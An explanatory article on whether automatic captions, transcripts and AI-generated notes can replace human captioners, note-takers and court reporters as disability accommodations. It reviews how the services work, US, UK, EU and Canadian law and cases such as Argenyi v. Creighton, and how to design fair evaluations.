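# Testing whether AI captions, transcripts and notes can replace human disability accommodations

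## What human captioners, note-takers and court reporters provide

A disability accommodation is a change or service that lets a disabled person take part on equal terms with others; UK law calls it a reasonable adjustment. When speech is the barrier, another person has usually provided the accommodation. A captioner types a lecture onto a screen for a deaf student, or a classmate shares notes with a student who cannot write. Courts also employ reporters, whose transcripts serve the judge and every party, whether or not anyone in the room is disabled. Universities, courts and other public bodies are now replacing some of these people with automatic speech recognition (ASR), which turns speech into text, and with language models that condense the text into notes.

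Public bodies switch to software partly because trained people are in short supply. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Court Reporters and Simultaneous Captioners*, counted about 17,700 jobs in the two occupations in 2024 and projects no growth over ten years. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) write in *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* that trained captioners are both scarce and expensive, so many events go without. A public body that switches to software still has a legal duty to disabled people, and judging whether the software meets that duty requires knowing what the person it replaced did.

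### Word-for-word captioning

Communication Access Realtime Translation (CART) is live, nearly word-for-word captioning by a trained person for a deaf or hard of hearing reader. Many CART captioners use a stenotype, a machine with 22 keys and a number bar. They write by sound (PEPNet, *CART Communication Access Realtime Translation*), pressing several keys at once, and software matches each combination to English words and displays them. The University of Washington's *What is real-time captioning?* (2025) attributes the slight delay to the time the captioner needs to hear and enter the words and the computer needs to process them. Stanford University's *Interpreting and Captioning Services* puts the delay at two to three seconds.

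A captioner who writes by sound has to resolve ambiguities quickly. *The CART Captioner's Manual*, from the National Court Reporters Association (NCRA), the US professional body, gives the example of "contractor" and "contract or". The NCRA's certification test for captioners runs at 180 words a minute.

Other captioners and reporters use voice writing. As the Bar Association of San Francisco explains in *Voice Writing*, the writer repeats every word into a mask that keeps the sound from the room, and speech recognition software converts the dictation into text. A human captioning service may therefore already use speech recognition. The software processes one clear, practised voice instead of many, and the writer adds the speakers' names and punctuation.

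### Meaning-for-meaning captioning

Some services put text on a screen during the event but condense what people say. The best known are TypeWell and C-Print. A college of Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT) developed C-Print. A C-Print captionist types abbreviations by sound on an ordinary laptop, so that "sstm" becomes "system". Typing still usually falls behind a lecturer who speaks at about 150 words a minute, so RIT trains captionists to cut words while keeping the meaning. In an example from RIT's *Commonly Asked Questions*, a lecturer uses two sentences and 26 words to link some "personal factors" to family roles in chapter 5, and the C-Print version uses one sentence of 20 words. Training can take as little as two months, whereas a CART provider typically earns a degree, according to pn2's *Speech-to-Text Services*, a guide for colleges.

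Providers disagree about which kind of text serves the reader better. NCRA argues for complete text because it lets the reader, not the captioner, decide what matters. TypeWell, in *What does "meaning-for-meaning" mean?* (2025), says that verbatim text can be cumbersome to read live, and that its transcribers also convey emphasis, pauses and body language. Each is promoting its own service, but verbatim text is a lot to read. RIT's *HIST 330 Deafness and Technology* puts an hour of CART, with every false start and filler phrase, at about 25 pages.

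### Notes

A note-taker writes down the important points of a class and gives the notes to the student afterwards. Deaf students follow a class by watching an interpreter, captions or the speaker, and have to look away to write, as DCMP, a US captioning and accessibility programme, explains in *Notetaking*. Texas A&M University typically reserves peer note-takers for these students and for others who cannot take notes at all, such as those with significant physical impairments. Students with ADHD or learning disabilities more often get help with taking their own notes, such as copies of the slides, an audio recorder or permission to photograph the board.

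Human note-taking services vary in quality and speed. A volunteer at Texas Tech University shares a copy of their own notes, generally within 24 hours, while at Texas A&M the wait can be a few days. DCMP cites research in which deaf students complained that notes from untrained peers were unreadable, inaccurate and late, and found trained note-takers more helpful. Where the human service is a copy of a classmate's notes, AI notes have a lower standard to match than AI captions do.

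TypeWell describes its transcripts as much more detailed than notes, and its transcribers in schools sometimes trim the transcripts after class because the full text can overwhelm a pupil. NC State University still expects students who receive a peer's notes to work through the material themselves (*Class Notes*).

### The court reporter's certificate

A court reporter makes and certifies the official verbatim record of a proceeding. Under *Title 28* of the U.S. Code, which governs the federal courts, a transcript that the reporter has certified is "prima facie a correct statement" of the testimony, so the court presumes it correct until someone shows otherwise. The statute allows sound recording as well as shorthand, but it still requires a designated individual to certify the transcript. On the Ohio Third District Court of Appeals form *Certificate (Complete transcript)* (2018), the reporter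 also certifies having been "personally present in the courtroom" throughout. Someone who only checks a machine transcript afterward could certify its accuracy, but could not certify having been present.

Court reporters must vouch for the record, so they interrupt proceedings when they need to. In *How to Interrupt Proceedings*, the Court Reporters Board of California tells them to stop people who talk too fast or over one another, and never to write "(Inaudible)", because a live reporter has to interrupt instead.

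CART in a courtroom is a separate service from official court reporting. A CART captioner may follow a deaf juror into the jury room, where no official reporter goes. The captioner also adds laughter, alarms and simpler synonyms that the official transcript would leave out. The captioner's text carries a disclaimer that it is a rough draft and may not be totally verbatim. Under NCRA's *Captioners Code of Professional Ethics*, members should not act as captioner and official reporter at the same time. If no one else is available, the official record takes priority, and the captioner must tell the court and the deaf person what will be missing from the display.

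### How software produces live text and notes

Current speech recognition is a close relative of the chatbot. Engineers at Alibaba set out one design in *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026):

1. An audio encoder, which is a neural network, converts the sound into a sequence of numbers that represent its acoustic features.
2. An adapter converts that sequence into a form that a large language model accepts as input.
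3. The language model generates the transcript one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the sound, on the tokens before it, and on any instruction or vocabulary list that the operator supplied.
4. In live use the software displays provisional text while the person is talking. When the utterance ends, it transcribes the whole of it again and refreshes the display.

The language model's general knowledge helps distinguish words that sound alike, but it can also produce fluent text when the audio gives little evidence of what was said. *Confucius4-R2T2* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) notes that recognition models can hallucinate words on audio that contains no speech. Human captioners make different kinds of mistakes, and *Twenty-First Century Captioning Technology, Metrics and Usability*, by researchers at Gallaudet University, links much of the frustration among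 caption readers to the new types of error in automatic captions. The University of Georgia warns its staff that automatic captions are less accurate with jargon, accents, multiple speakers and background noise, all of which are common in seminars.

Transcribing speech live is harder than transcribing it afterwards because the right reading of a word often depends on the words after it. In tests for *Decode Early, Verify Late* (2026), the last provisional text matched, at the median, the first 88% of the final transcript's words on one set of recordings and the first 82% on another. Readers see words change after reading them, which Kuhn and colleagues describe as distracting. Huang and colleagues built a model that never changes text once it has appeared, and that waits for more audio when the sound so far doesn't settle the next word.

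Captioning software is more accurate when it can process more audio before transcribing it. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) reports that, on Alibaba's own English test recordings, errors amounted to 13.4% of the words spoken when the system ran live at a delay setting of 400 milliseconds, and 11.8% when it processed each recording whole. At its fastest setting, running on a powerful server chip, the live system displayed words in under 300 milliseconds, while Stanford's human captioners need two to three seconds.

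AI note-taking tools give a language model the transcript and an instruction to summarise it, and the model generates the notes token by token. Because the model has only the transcript, it cannot check a doubtful word against the audio, so a recognition error can appear in the notes as fact. The method also doesn't prevent the model from adding claims that the transcript doesn't support.

People can also correct automatic captions as they appear. Kuhn and colleagues had 60 volunteers, most of them students, do this in groups of three during a ten-minute video, and the error rate fell from 9.3% to 6.2%. But the correctors answered an average of 4 questions about the video correctly, compared with 5.5 for people who only watched, and 33 of the correctors said they could not follow the content at all. A classmate who corrects captions for a deaf student may miss much of the class.

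### What captioners do besides writing words

NCRA's manual and code ask for a good deal that a count of wrong words would not register.

- The captioner prepares vocabulary, collecting the syllabus, names and technical terms beforehand and entering them in a dictionary for the job. Recognition software can use a word list too, if somebody supplies one.
- Each speaker gets a label. The live version of Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR has no speaker labels; only versions that process finished audio provide them.
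- Sounds go into the text: laughter, an alarm, papers shuffling, even silence. The live Qwen version does not identify sounds either.
- If a sentence is lost, the captioner can ask for a repeat. Remote captioners need the reader's permission to interrupt.
- Failing that, the captioner admits the gap by writing "(inaudible)", and the reader knows that something is missing. A recogniser that outputs a plausible guess leaves no such mark.
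- Some captioners speak for the reader. A C-Print user can type a question, and the captionist will voice it to the class.
- Captioners whose skills fall short of the assignment should withdraw, and those in colleges should tell the client if CART does not seem to be working for the student.

The profession set these rules for itself. A tired captioner with a bad audio line will not meet all of them, but they still describe the service the institution was paying for.

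### Three jobs and three groups in one seminar

Captions, transcripts and summaries serve different purposes, even though software can generate all three from a single recording.

| Job | Usual human provider | When it has to be right | Cost of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live access to speech | CART or meaning-for-meaning captioner | Within seconds | The reader cannot follow or reply |
| Lasting record | Court reporter | Whenever someone relies on it | A false or missing statement stands as what was said |
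| Study notes | Peer or professional note-taker | Before the student needs to study | The student learns from wrong or thin material |

A poor substitute can harm people who read the captions, transcripts or notes, people whose speech is transcribed, and people who cannot take notes themselves. A two-hour seminar might include a deaf student, a student who stutters and a student with ADHD. At 150 words a minute, the discussion would run to about 18,000 words, or roughly 50 pages of CART transcript.

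A deaf student needs live access above all. Even a perfect caption is little use for asking a question if it appears ten seconds late, because the talk may have moved on. The student can't write while reading captions, so they also need notes. If they speak aloud and deafness has affected their voice, the software has to recognise their speech. One person can belong to all three groups.

When a student who stutters makes an argument in class, a deaf classmate receives it only through the captions. The speaker may have asked for no accommodation and may never look at the screen. A human captioner can wait out a block or ask for a repeat. If software drops or garbles the sentence, quite possibly nobody notices, because the hearing students heard the point and the deaf student has no way of knowing it was made. Human services also differ in how they write a stutter. The University of Illinois,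 in *A Captioner's Quick Guide*, has video captioners spell it out with hyphens, as in "T-t-t-today", while C-Print leaves false starts out. Spelling out the stutter shows it to the whole room, and the speaker may well have a preference about that.

The student with ADHD can hear and write but loses stretches of a long discussion, and a fifty-page transcript would help little. Under an approach like Texas A&M's, this student would probably get slides and a recorder rather than a note-taker, so an AI summary would replace those. The summary has to include the important points and report them accurately, because a student who missed ten minutes cannot tell when it omits a classmate's argument or credits it to someone else.

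Most seminars need no official record. But if the university keeps the transcript and later consults it in a complaint or a dispute over a mark, it becomes an official record that no reporter has certified.

When a captioner and a note-taker both attend, each listens independently, so a word the captioner mishears does not end up in the notes. If one AI product produces the captions, transcript and summary, an error in the captions can carry through to the other two. For example, if the product fails to recognize the speech of a student who stutters, that student's comments can be missing from all three.

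## What the law requires of a substitute

US disability law has no special rule for software that replaces a captioner or note-taker, so a university has the same obligations to a disabled student whether a person or a program produces the text. The main statute is the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990. Title II covers state and local bodies, including public universities and state courts, and Title III covers private institutions that serve the public, including private universities. The Justice Department writes the regulations under both. The act does not cover federal courts, which provide interpreters and captioning under the judiciary's own policy.

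### Effective communication

*§ 35.160 General* (2019), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires public bodies under Title II to take appropriate steps to make communication with disabled people "as effective as communications with others". Under this standard, known as effective communication, a deaf student's access is compared with a hearing student's, rather than with a human captioner's work. An AI product could therefore match a poor captioner and still break the rule, or score slightly below a good one and comply, provided the student could follow the class and take part as the others did. The human service is still important evidence, because it is usually what the student asked for and has already used.

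Which aid a person needs depends on how that person communicates, on the nature, length and complexity of the communication, and on the setting. A vendor's average accuracy across many recordings is therefore weak evidence that its captions will meet a particular person's needs. Captions that work for a ten-minute briefing at a service desk may fail in a two-hour seminar, and captions that suit one deaf student may not suit another.

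The regulation also requires aids to be provided in accessible formats, in a timely manner, and in a way that protects the person's privacy and independence. Caption delay is therefore a legal issue as well as a technical one. To cover privacy and independence, a tester would also check who receives the class recording and whether the student can use the service without asking a neighbour what was just said. Except in an emergency, a public body may not rely on an adult companion to interpret unless the disabled person asks for that and the companion agrees. A university that relied on a student's friend to fill gaps in the captions would probably violate that rule.

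The duty also covers people who don't read the captions. A student who stutters is a participant with a disability too, so the rule covers communication with that student. If the software garbles the student's argument, the university may have failed both the student and a deaf classmate who reads the text. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 36.303 Auxiliary aids and services* (2023), the Title III rule, lists note-takers among the aids for deaf and hard of hearing people. But a student who needs notes because of ADHD would more often rely on the act's separate requirement of reasonable modifications to policies and practices.

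Neither regulation requires that a person produce the captions. The Title III list includes "real-time computer-aided transcription services" and real-time captioning, and ends with a catch-all for other effective methods. Both regulations set technical conditions for sign-language interpreting by video: a dedicated high-speed connection, images without lag or blur, a picture large enough to show the interpreter's hands and face, and training for the people who set up the equipment. The Justice Department has set no such conditions for live captions, so the general standard applies.

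### Whose choice counts, and who has to prove what

Title II and Title III differ on who chooses the aid. A public university must give "primary consideration" to what the disabled person requests. According to the Justice Department's commentary, reprinted in Corada's *35.160 General*, it must honour that choice unless it can demonstrate that another effective means exists or that the requested one would be an undue burden. A private university should consult the person whenever possible, but it makes the final decision, provided that the method it chooses results in effective communication.

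When a student at a state university asks for CART and the university offers automatic captions instead, the university has to show that the captions are effective, and the student doesn't first have to show that they fail. A private university has more freedom to choose what it offers, but it still breaks the rule if it picks automatic captions and they don't work.

A public body need not take a step that would fundamentally alter its programme or impose undue financial and administrative burdens, but it must prove that the step would do so. The head of the body, or someone the head designates, must make the decision after considering all the resources available for the programme, and must put the reasons in writing. A disability office does not meet these conditions just by showing that AI captions are cheaper than CART.

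A body that proves the burden must still do whatever else it can, short of that burden, so that disabled people receive the service "to the maximum extent possible". Automatic captions could be lawful at that point even if they are plainly worse than CART. The tester then has to ask whether any other affordable option would be better, rather than whether the captions are effective. Recorded lectures with corrected captions might be better, or a captioner for the seminars alone.

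### Section 504

Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 bars disability discrimination in any programme that receives federal money and in federal agencies' own programmes. Most universities take federal funds, so both Title III and Section 504 usually apply to private ones. Federal agencies write their own communication rules under Section 504. One of these, the eCFR's *§ 406.160 Communications*, also requires the agency to give primary consideration to the disabled person's request.

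The two statutes are similar but not identical. Berzon (2013), in *K.M. v. Tustin Unified School District*, pointed out that a plaintiff under Section 504 must show a denial "solely by reason of" disability, while a plaintiff under Title II need only show that disability was a motivating factor. Other courts treat the case law under the two statutes as interchangeable in disputes about aids and services.

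### Two cases on live captions for students

*K.M. v. Tustin* joined the cases of K.M. and D.H., two deaf or hard of hearing pupils in southern California whose school districts had refused them CART and offered other help. K.M.'s school had tried CART and TypeWell and concluded that K.M. needed neither. The districts relied on the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act, which requires schools to provide an education suited to each disabled child. Under the Supreme Court's reading of that act, a school has done enough for a child in an ordinary classroom if its plan should enable the child to pass and move up a grade. Both pupils were passing and moving up, and two district courts held that their ADA claims therefore failed as well.

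The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed. Berzon's opinion found three important differences between the two laws. Unlike the education act, Title II gives primary weight to the pupil's own request and allows a defence of undue burden. Title II also requires an equal opportunity to take part, while the education act sets only a minimum standard. A school could comply with the education act and still violate Title II, so a court has to analyse each claim separately.

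The court sent both cases back, without ordering CART, because neither district court had considered whether the communication was actually effective. The court had also relied on the Justice Department's reading of its own regulation, a kind of deference the Supreme Court limited in 2019 in *Kisor v. Wilkie*. The comparison of the two texts would probably hold up without that deference, since the word "equal" appears in only one of them.

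The students' evidence is more useful to a tester than the holding. Teachers said that K.M. followed discussions well and took part like anyone else. K.M. testified to hearing the teachers most of the time but having trouble with classmates and videos, and to keeping up only through intense concentration that was exhausting by the end of the day. D.H. also described being "drained". Observers could not see any of this, and neither marks nor a comprehension quiz would have shown it. A trial that measures only how many questions students answer correctly could pass a service that demands twice the effort, so testers have to measure effort too.

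In *Argenyi v. Creighton University*, Michael Argenyi sued a private medical school in Nebraska. Argenyi had used CART since the eighth grade and had graduated from Seattle University, which provided it, with an average of 3.87 out of 4. Creighton offered an FM system, which sends sound straight to cochlear implants. When Argenyi reported after two weeks that this did not work, Creighton added enhanced note-taking. In the second year it offered an interpreter for lectures and a seat beside the instructor in small groups. It refused to allow an interpreter in the clinic, even at Argenyi's own expense. Argenyi borrowed about $114,000 over the two years to pay for captioning and interpreting.

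The district court ruled for Creighton. It dismissed Argenyi's own account as self-serving and held that medical school had been "uncomfortable or difficult" but not beyond Argenyi's capacity. The appeals court rejected both steps in *Argenyi v. Creighton University* (Murphy, 2013). It held that a court must weigh a disabled person's testimony with particular care, since that person knows best what works. It also held that an aid can be necessary even if the student would not be completely shut out without it. Creighton had to give Argenyi an equal opportunity to gain the same benefit as other students, though not an identical result.

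Argenyi had passed every course, including the clinical ones, but still had a viable legal claim. One fact supporting it was that he had left a consultation with the parents of a two-month-old patient without knowing why the baby was in hospital.

An ear specialist had also tested the FM system and found that, with background noise, Argenyi understood 38% of speech, and that the device made understanding worse than having no device. Nobody at Creighton seems to have checked this before offering the system. Automatic captions could also make understanding worse for someone who lip-reads, by drawing their eyes to a screen of wrong words. A test that compares only two captioning services would not detect this, so the test also needs a condition with no captions.

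Creighton offered better notes in place of live captions, and a school today could make the same offer with AI notes. Those notes can be excellent and still not help a student who needs to follow the discussion while it is happening.

After the appeal, a jury found that Creighton had discriminated and that paying for the interpreters would not have been an undue burden, according to the National Association of the Deaf, whose lawyers worked on the case. The judge then ordered the school to provide CART and interpreters, Inside Higher Ed reported. The Associated Press (2014) reported a $478,000 award for legal fees, but the judge did not make Creighton repay the roughly $110,000 Argenyi had spent. A student who successfully challenges an inadequate substitute can therefore still face years of delay and bear much of the expense.

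### Captions at the White House

The most recent large case is about whether captions can replace sign language. The White House stopped providing American Sign Language (ASL) interpreting at press briefings in January 2025. The National Association of the Deaf and two deaf people sued under Section 504, and the government answered that captions and written transcripts were enough.

On November 4, 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered the government to restore American Sign Language (ASL) interpreting at announced briefings by the president or the press secretary. In *National Association of the Deaf v. Trump* (2025), the court explained that ASL is a separate language with its own grammar, and that many deaf Americans who use it read little English. For them an English caption is in a language they do not know, and "it can hardly be called an accommodation at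 all". The government did not argue that interpreting would be a practical burden. It objected that interpreters would intrude on the president's control of the image he presents, and the judge found that this did not justify refusing to provide them.

The ruling is preliminary: the judge found the plaintiffs likely to win but did not finally decide the case. It also isn't a ruling against captions in general, since many deaf and hard of hearing people read English fluently and prefer them. But even captions with no errors would not help these plaintiffs, so testers have to establish whether a person reads the language of a transcript before they score its accuracy.

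The government also lost partly because it brought no evidence. The plaintiffs filed expert declarations on how deaf people read English, while the government only asserted that captions should suffice. A university that adopts automatic captions based only on a vendor's claims could be in the same position.

The case is now before the federal appeals court in Washington. The government filed its brief in March 2026, and nine disability groups filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs in June, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *National Association of the Deaf v. Trump*. Disability Scoop's *White House Wants To Make It Harder For People With Disabilities* (2026) reported in July that the government now argues mainly that individuals have no right to sue federal agencies under Section 504 and must use the general law on challenging agency decisions. As of ACLU of D.C.'s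 *National Association of the Deaf v. Trump* (2026), the court had not yet set a date for argument. A win for the government would make it harder to challenge a poor substitute at a federal agency, but state universities would still face suits under Title II because the argument concerns suits against federal agencies.

None of these three rulings depended on a test of captioning software. The Justice Department came closer in 2016, when it found that the University of California, Berkeley had violated Title II with its free online lectures, in part because some had inaccurate and incomplete automatic captions. Berkeley agreed to a court-supervised settlement in 2022. Those findings concerned recordings, whose captions could have been corrected before publication. That is easier to require than correct live captions two seconds after each word is spoken.

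### Web standards and television rules

Public bodies often prefer a technical standard to a case-by-case duty because they can check compliance in advance. The usual standard is the World Wide Web Consortium's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). Version 2.1 requires captions on recorded video with sound at level A, the basic level, and on live video with sound at level AA, which is stricter. The captions must convey speech and any other sound that a viewer needs to understand the content. Live speech recognition software that leaves out alarms and laughter could fail for that reason alone.

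The criteria set no maximum error rate or delay. According to the consortium's guidance for video makers, automatic captions are not good enough unless someone has confirmed that they are fully accurate. Nobody can confirm that in time during a live event, so auditors must judge how many mistakes are too many, and they could easily disagree.

In April 2024 the Justice Department made WCAG 2.1 level AA binding on the websites and mobile apps of state and local bodies. It has since moved the original 2026 and 2027 compliance dates back by a year. *Captions, audio description and CART are separate purchases* (LoPresti, 2026) quotes the current text, which sets a date of April 26, 2027 for bodies serving 50,000 people or more. *§ 35.160 General* (2026), an unofficial reference page, gives April 26, 2028 for smaller bodies and special districts. A state university counts the population of its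 state, so nearly all state universities face the earlier date.

The web rule covers lectures that the university streams or posts online, but not the screen at the front of a classroom. LoPresti, who writes for a company that sells compliance services, warns buyers against treating all "captioning services" as one purchase, because captions on web video and live transcription for a person who requested it fall under different rules. A university could pass an audit of every video on its site and still fail to meet its obligation to a student who requested CART.

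In 2014 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadcasting and telephones, required television captions to be accurate, synchronous with the speech, complete, and placed so that they don't cover other important content. It made allowance for the difficulty of live programmes and set no numerical threshold for any of the four requirements, so a tester has no official pass mark to apply. In 2019 a group of organisations for deaf and hard of hearing people asked the commission to adopt measurable standards and to address automatic captions directly.

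### How the FCC came to allow automatic telephone captions

The FCC has gone further on telephone calls, approving a service with no human captioner. Internet Protocol Captioned Telephone Service is for people who can speak on the phone but have trouble hearing the other party. They listen while reading captions of what the other party says. A federal fund pays the provider by the minute. For years, the captions mostly came from an assistant who listened to the call and worked like a voice writer.

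The ADA, which predates AI captioning, requires telephone relay services to be "functionally equivalent" to the way a hearing person uses the phone. By the late 2010s, the use and cost of captioned calls were growing fast, and speech recognition software had improved enough to caption calls without a human assistant. In June 2018 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that fully automatic captioning could count as a relay service and that the federal relay fund could pay for it.

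The commission relied largely on tests by MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. MITRE found that automatic captions were comparable in accuracy to those from assisted services and appeared sooner. The commission's other reasons included greater privacy without an assistant on the line, lower cost, and the software's ability to handle a sudden surge of calls. Companies that wanted to offer the service had to apply for certification and support their claims about its quality. From 2020 the commission granted conditional certifications to companies that offered automatic captions with no assistant.

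Organisations for people with hearing loss mainly objected that the commission had approved automatic captions before adopting any measure of caption quality, though they did not oppose the technology outright. They worried about callers with accents, noisy lines, and emergency calls, where one wrong number in an address could send help to the wrong street. Nobody could say how much worse an automatic service might be for such calls before the commission would withdraw approval.

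That objection seems right, and it applies beyond the telephone. MITRE compared one captioning service with another, while the statutory comparison is between a person with hearing loss and a hearing caller. If the assisted service was slow and patchy, matching it proved little about equivalence. The finding also doesn't carry over to a seminar. A phone call usually has one person to caption, speaking close to a microphone, and the user can ask that person to repeat something. In a class of fifteen, the student would have to interrupt the discussion to do that.

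The case for the commission's decision is that automatic captions were faster, and speed matters a lot in a conversation. Users could also, at least at first, choose a provider that still employed assistants, whereas students have no such choice at a university that removes all its captioners.

### The United Kingdom, the European Union and Canada

Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, a university or public body must take reasonable steps to provide an auxiliary aid if a disabled person would be at a substantial disadvantage without it, compared with people who are not disabled. The act defines "substantial" as more than minor or trivial. The body can't pass the cost on to the disabled person. For services and education the duty is also anticipatory, so a university has to plan for deaf students before any enrol.

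UK and American law both measure a disabled person's position against other people's, but they limit the duty differently. An American public body must provide effective communication unless it proves an undue burden, whereas a British one must do what is reasonable, which a tribunal or court decides by weighing cost, practicability and how much the step would help. British law also has no direct equivalent of primary consideration, although ignoring what a student asked for would be unlikely to help a university show that it acted reasonably.

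The British case *R (Rowley) v Minister for the Cabinet Office* (2021) involved nearly the same dispute as the White House case. The High Court held that the government had failed in its duty to a deaf woman by having no British Sign Language interpreter at two pandemic briefings in 2020, although the broadcasts had subtitles. It also held that using an interpreter on screen, rather than in the room, was lawful at the other briefings. The government had to remove the disadvantage but could choose how to do so.

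The European Accessibility Act, a directive that has applied since June 2025, regulates particular products and services sold to consumers, including computers, phones, banking, online shopping and access to television, but not lectures or court hearings. A 2016 directive covers the websites and apps of public bodies and relies on a European standard that incorporates WCAG 2.1 level AA. It exempts live audio and video, so a European public university can livestream a lecture without captions and still comply with the directive, though national equality law may give a deaf student a claim.

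Television regulators have been more willing to use numerical measures. Between 2013 and 2015, Ofcom, the UK broadcasting regulator, had broadcasters measure samples of their live subtitles with the NER score, in which trained raters weight each error by its severity. Ofcom published the results to encourage improvement but did not make the usual pass mark of 98 a legal minimum. The Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission had required 95% word accuracy for live English-language captions since 2012, under a test that counted harmless paraphrases as errors. In 2019 it replaced this rule with a minimum score of 98 on a Canadian version of NER.

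Both regulators adopted NER for television, where everyone gets the same captions and the regulator cannot ask each viewer what works, whereas a university captioning for one student can ask that student.

### What "equivalent" means in each

No rule described here guarantees a disabled person the same marks, verdict or understanding as everyone else, and *Argenyi* explicitly rejects that reading. The disagreement is over whether a service must give the particular disabled person an equal chance or only produce text that meets a set standard.

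| Rule | Meaning of "equivalent" | What a tester has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| ADA Title II | Equal opportunity, with primary weight to the person's request | Can this person follow and take part about as well as others in the same setting? |
| ADA Title III | Equal opportunity, with the provider choosing the method | The same, and did the provider consult the person? |
| Section 504 | Equal opportunity to gain the same benefit | Does the person get from the class or hearing what others get? |
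| UK Equality Act | No substantial disadvantage that reasonable steps would remove | How large a gap remains, and what would it take to close it? |
| FCC telephone relay | Functional equivalence to a hearing caller | Can the user hold an ordinary phone call, including an urgent one? |
| WCAG, the US web rule and the EU web directive | A fixed technical mark without a number for accuracy | Does the video have captions, and do they convey the speech and other needed sounds? |
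| Canadian television | A fixed technical mark: NER of 98 | What do trained raters score the captions? |

A fixed accuracy threshold is easier to test, and a good score is useful evidence under the other rules, since captions full of errors are unlikely to be effective for anyone. But the score measures only the text, so with the same captions, one student may follow the seminar while another, who lip-reads or reads English slowly, may not.

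Neither the ADA regulations nor the Equality Act specifies how many errors, how many seconds of delay or how much extra effort would make a service unequal, and the courts have treated this as a question of fact in each case. A university that wants to set a largest acceptable shortfall has to choose the figure itself and be ready to defend it to the students affected.

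## Choosing whose needs to test, what to compare with and which recordings to use

Before scoring any captions, an evaluator has to decide what the disabled person needs to do with the text, which service the software has to match, and what speech to use to test both. A careless choice can determine the result in advance.

### Step one: list what the person must be able to do

The law protects a person's chance to take part, so the test should start from a written list of what taking part requires. For most students, this includes at least following the class as it happens, answering in time to join the discussion, studying the material later, and checking exactly what someone said. If the software may misrecognise a student's speech, the list also needs to require that classmates who read the captions receive what that student said.

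The disability office should write the list with the people who will use the service. In 3Play Media's presentation *Best Practices in Providing Effective Accommodations for Deaf Students* (2025), Kate Lewandowski and Lore Kinast call students the experts on their own accommodations. Both are from the National Deaf Center, a federally funded US centre that advises colleges. A campus coordinator in the same presentation can guess a student's needs from a hearing test, but warns that the guess may be wrong.

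Averages across deaf people are also a poor guide to what one student needs. Kuhn and colleagues asked 25 deaf and hard of hearing people to rate the importance of several caption features from 1 to 7. Accuracy averaged 6.2, capitalisation 5.9 and punctuation 5.5. Short delay averaged only 5.4, although at least half the group gave it a 7, so the others must have rated it much lower. Thompson, Waller and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Caption Metrics Broken?* that delay bothered hard of hearing viewers more than deaf viewers, probably because many hard of hearing viewers listen while they read and late text clashes with the sound. The list should therefore record whether the student also listens or lip-reads.

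Each line should describe something an observer could see happen or fail to happen. "Answer a question put to the whole group before the group moves on" is specific enough because it includes a situation and a deadline, while "understand the seminar" is too vague.

The list also needs the details that do the most harm when they are wrong. Hanuschock and Silverman (2026), in *Innovation for Access*, report on 842 AI caption users who answered an American Foundation for the Blind survey. Of the 54 who were deaf or hard of hearing, 13 said a caption error had hurt them. One respondent's captions gave the wrong date for a citizenship ceremony. In a course, the comparable details are deadlines, doses and exam dates.

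A saved transcript does not meet the "study later" need. UC Davis tells its staff that transcripts alone are rarely enough for review, and Stanford's Office of Accessible Education says in *Captioning and Interpreting in The Classroom* that CART transcripts are not meant to replace course notes.

### Step two: choose the comparator

The evaluator can compare the software with the human service the university promised, the human service as actually delivered, or no service at all. The same software can pass one of these comparisons and fail another.

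Thompson and colleagues showed 216 caption users clips of live American television with either the broadcast captions, most of them probably made by people, or automatic ones. With the delay removed from both, viewers rated the broadcast captions 5.09 out of 7 and the automatic ones 5.20. When the broadcast captions ran their usual 7 to 12 seconds late and the automatic ones about 2 seconds late, the ratings were 3.66 and 4.81. The automatic captions' clear lead therefore came mostly from their shorter delay, an advantage they would not have over a classroom captioner who is two or three seconds behind.

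Using the promised service as the comparison holds AI to what the student agreed to, and prevents a university from lowering the bar by hiring a bad captioner first. Stanford's accessibility office promises "extremely accurate" text, a captioner who has seen the slides and vocabulary, a microphone for the lecturer, and captioning in breakout rooms. But "extremely accurate" isn't a number, and perhaps no captioner on a given campus has ever worked under those conditions. An evaluator can make the promise measurable by booking a certified captioner for the test sessions and supplying everything the university says captioners receive.

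The argument for comparing AI with the human service as delivered is that software should not have to beat an ideal that no student has experienced. In Thompson and colleagues' study, broadcast captions reached the usual NER pass mark of 98 on only 11 of 70 clips, though automatic captions reached it on just 4. In the National Deaf Center's survey of 65 disability offices, 22.6% of those that answered the question said requests for live captioning sometimes or often went unfilled. Lewandowski also described a college where remote captioning failed because of dropped connections, patchy audio and lecturers who forgot to let the captioner into the call.

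An evaluator who uses this comparator has to separate absences from errors. Suppose a captioner attends 36 of a student's 40 classes, and the student catches 90% of the main points in those classes and none in the other four, for an average of 81%. Software that conveyed 82% of the points in all 40 classes would have a higher average but serve the student worse in 36 of them. Keeping the captioner and using the software only for the four missed classes would raise the average to about 89%. Absences are therefore a good reason to use automatic captions as a backup, but a much weaker reason to dismiss the captioner.

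When a student would truly have no service, as at a talk they learned about only the day before, the right comparison is with no service. The evaluator should still run that comparison, because a poor aid can be worse than none, as Argenyi's FM system was. One student told the National Deaf Center that remote interpreting together with Otter.ai, an automatic transcription product, "severely limited my participation in class".

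### Does a shortage of captioners change the comparator?

The strongest argument for AI captions is their availability. Captioners are scarce, and booking them takes time. Columbia Health's *Request for Speech-to-Text Services* asks students for six weeks' notice for classes and three for campus events, and warns that providers can be hard to find. Automatic captions need no booking, and Jisc's *Exploring how AI can support deaf and hard of hearing students* (2026) notes that many platforms now include them as standard. On this argument, comparing software with an excellent captioner is a mistake, because the alternative at many events is no captions. A deaf student with decent captions everywhere might take more part in university life than one with excellent captions only in timetabled classes.

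The argument is right about those events, but it does not follow that a student's weekly seminar should be treated the same way. A shortage makes a service harder to buy but does not by itself lower the standard the university must meet.

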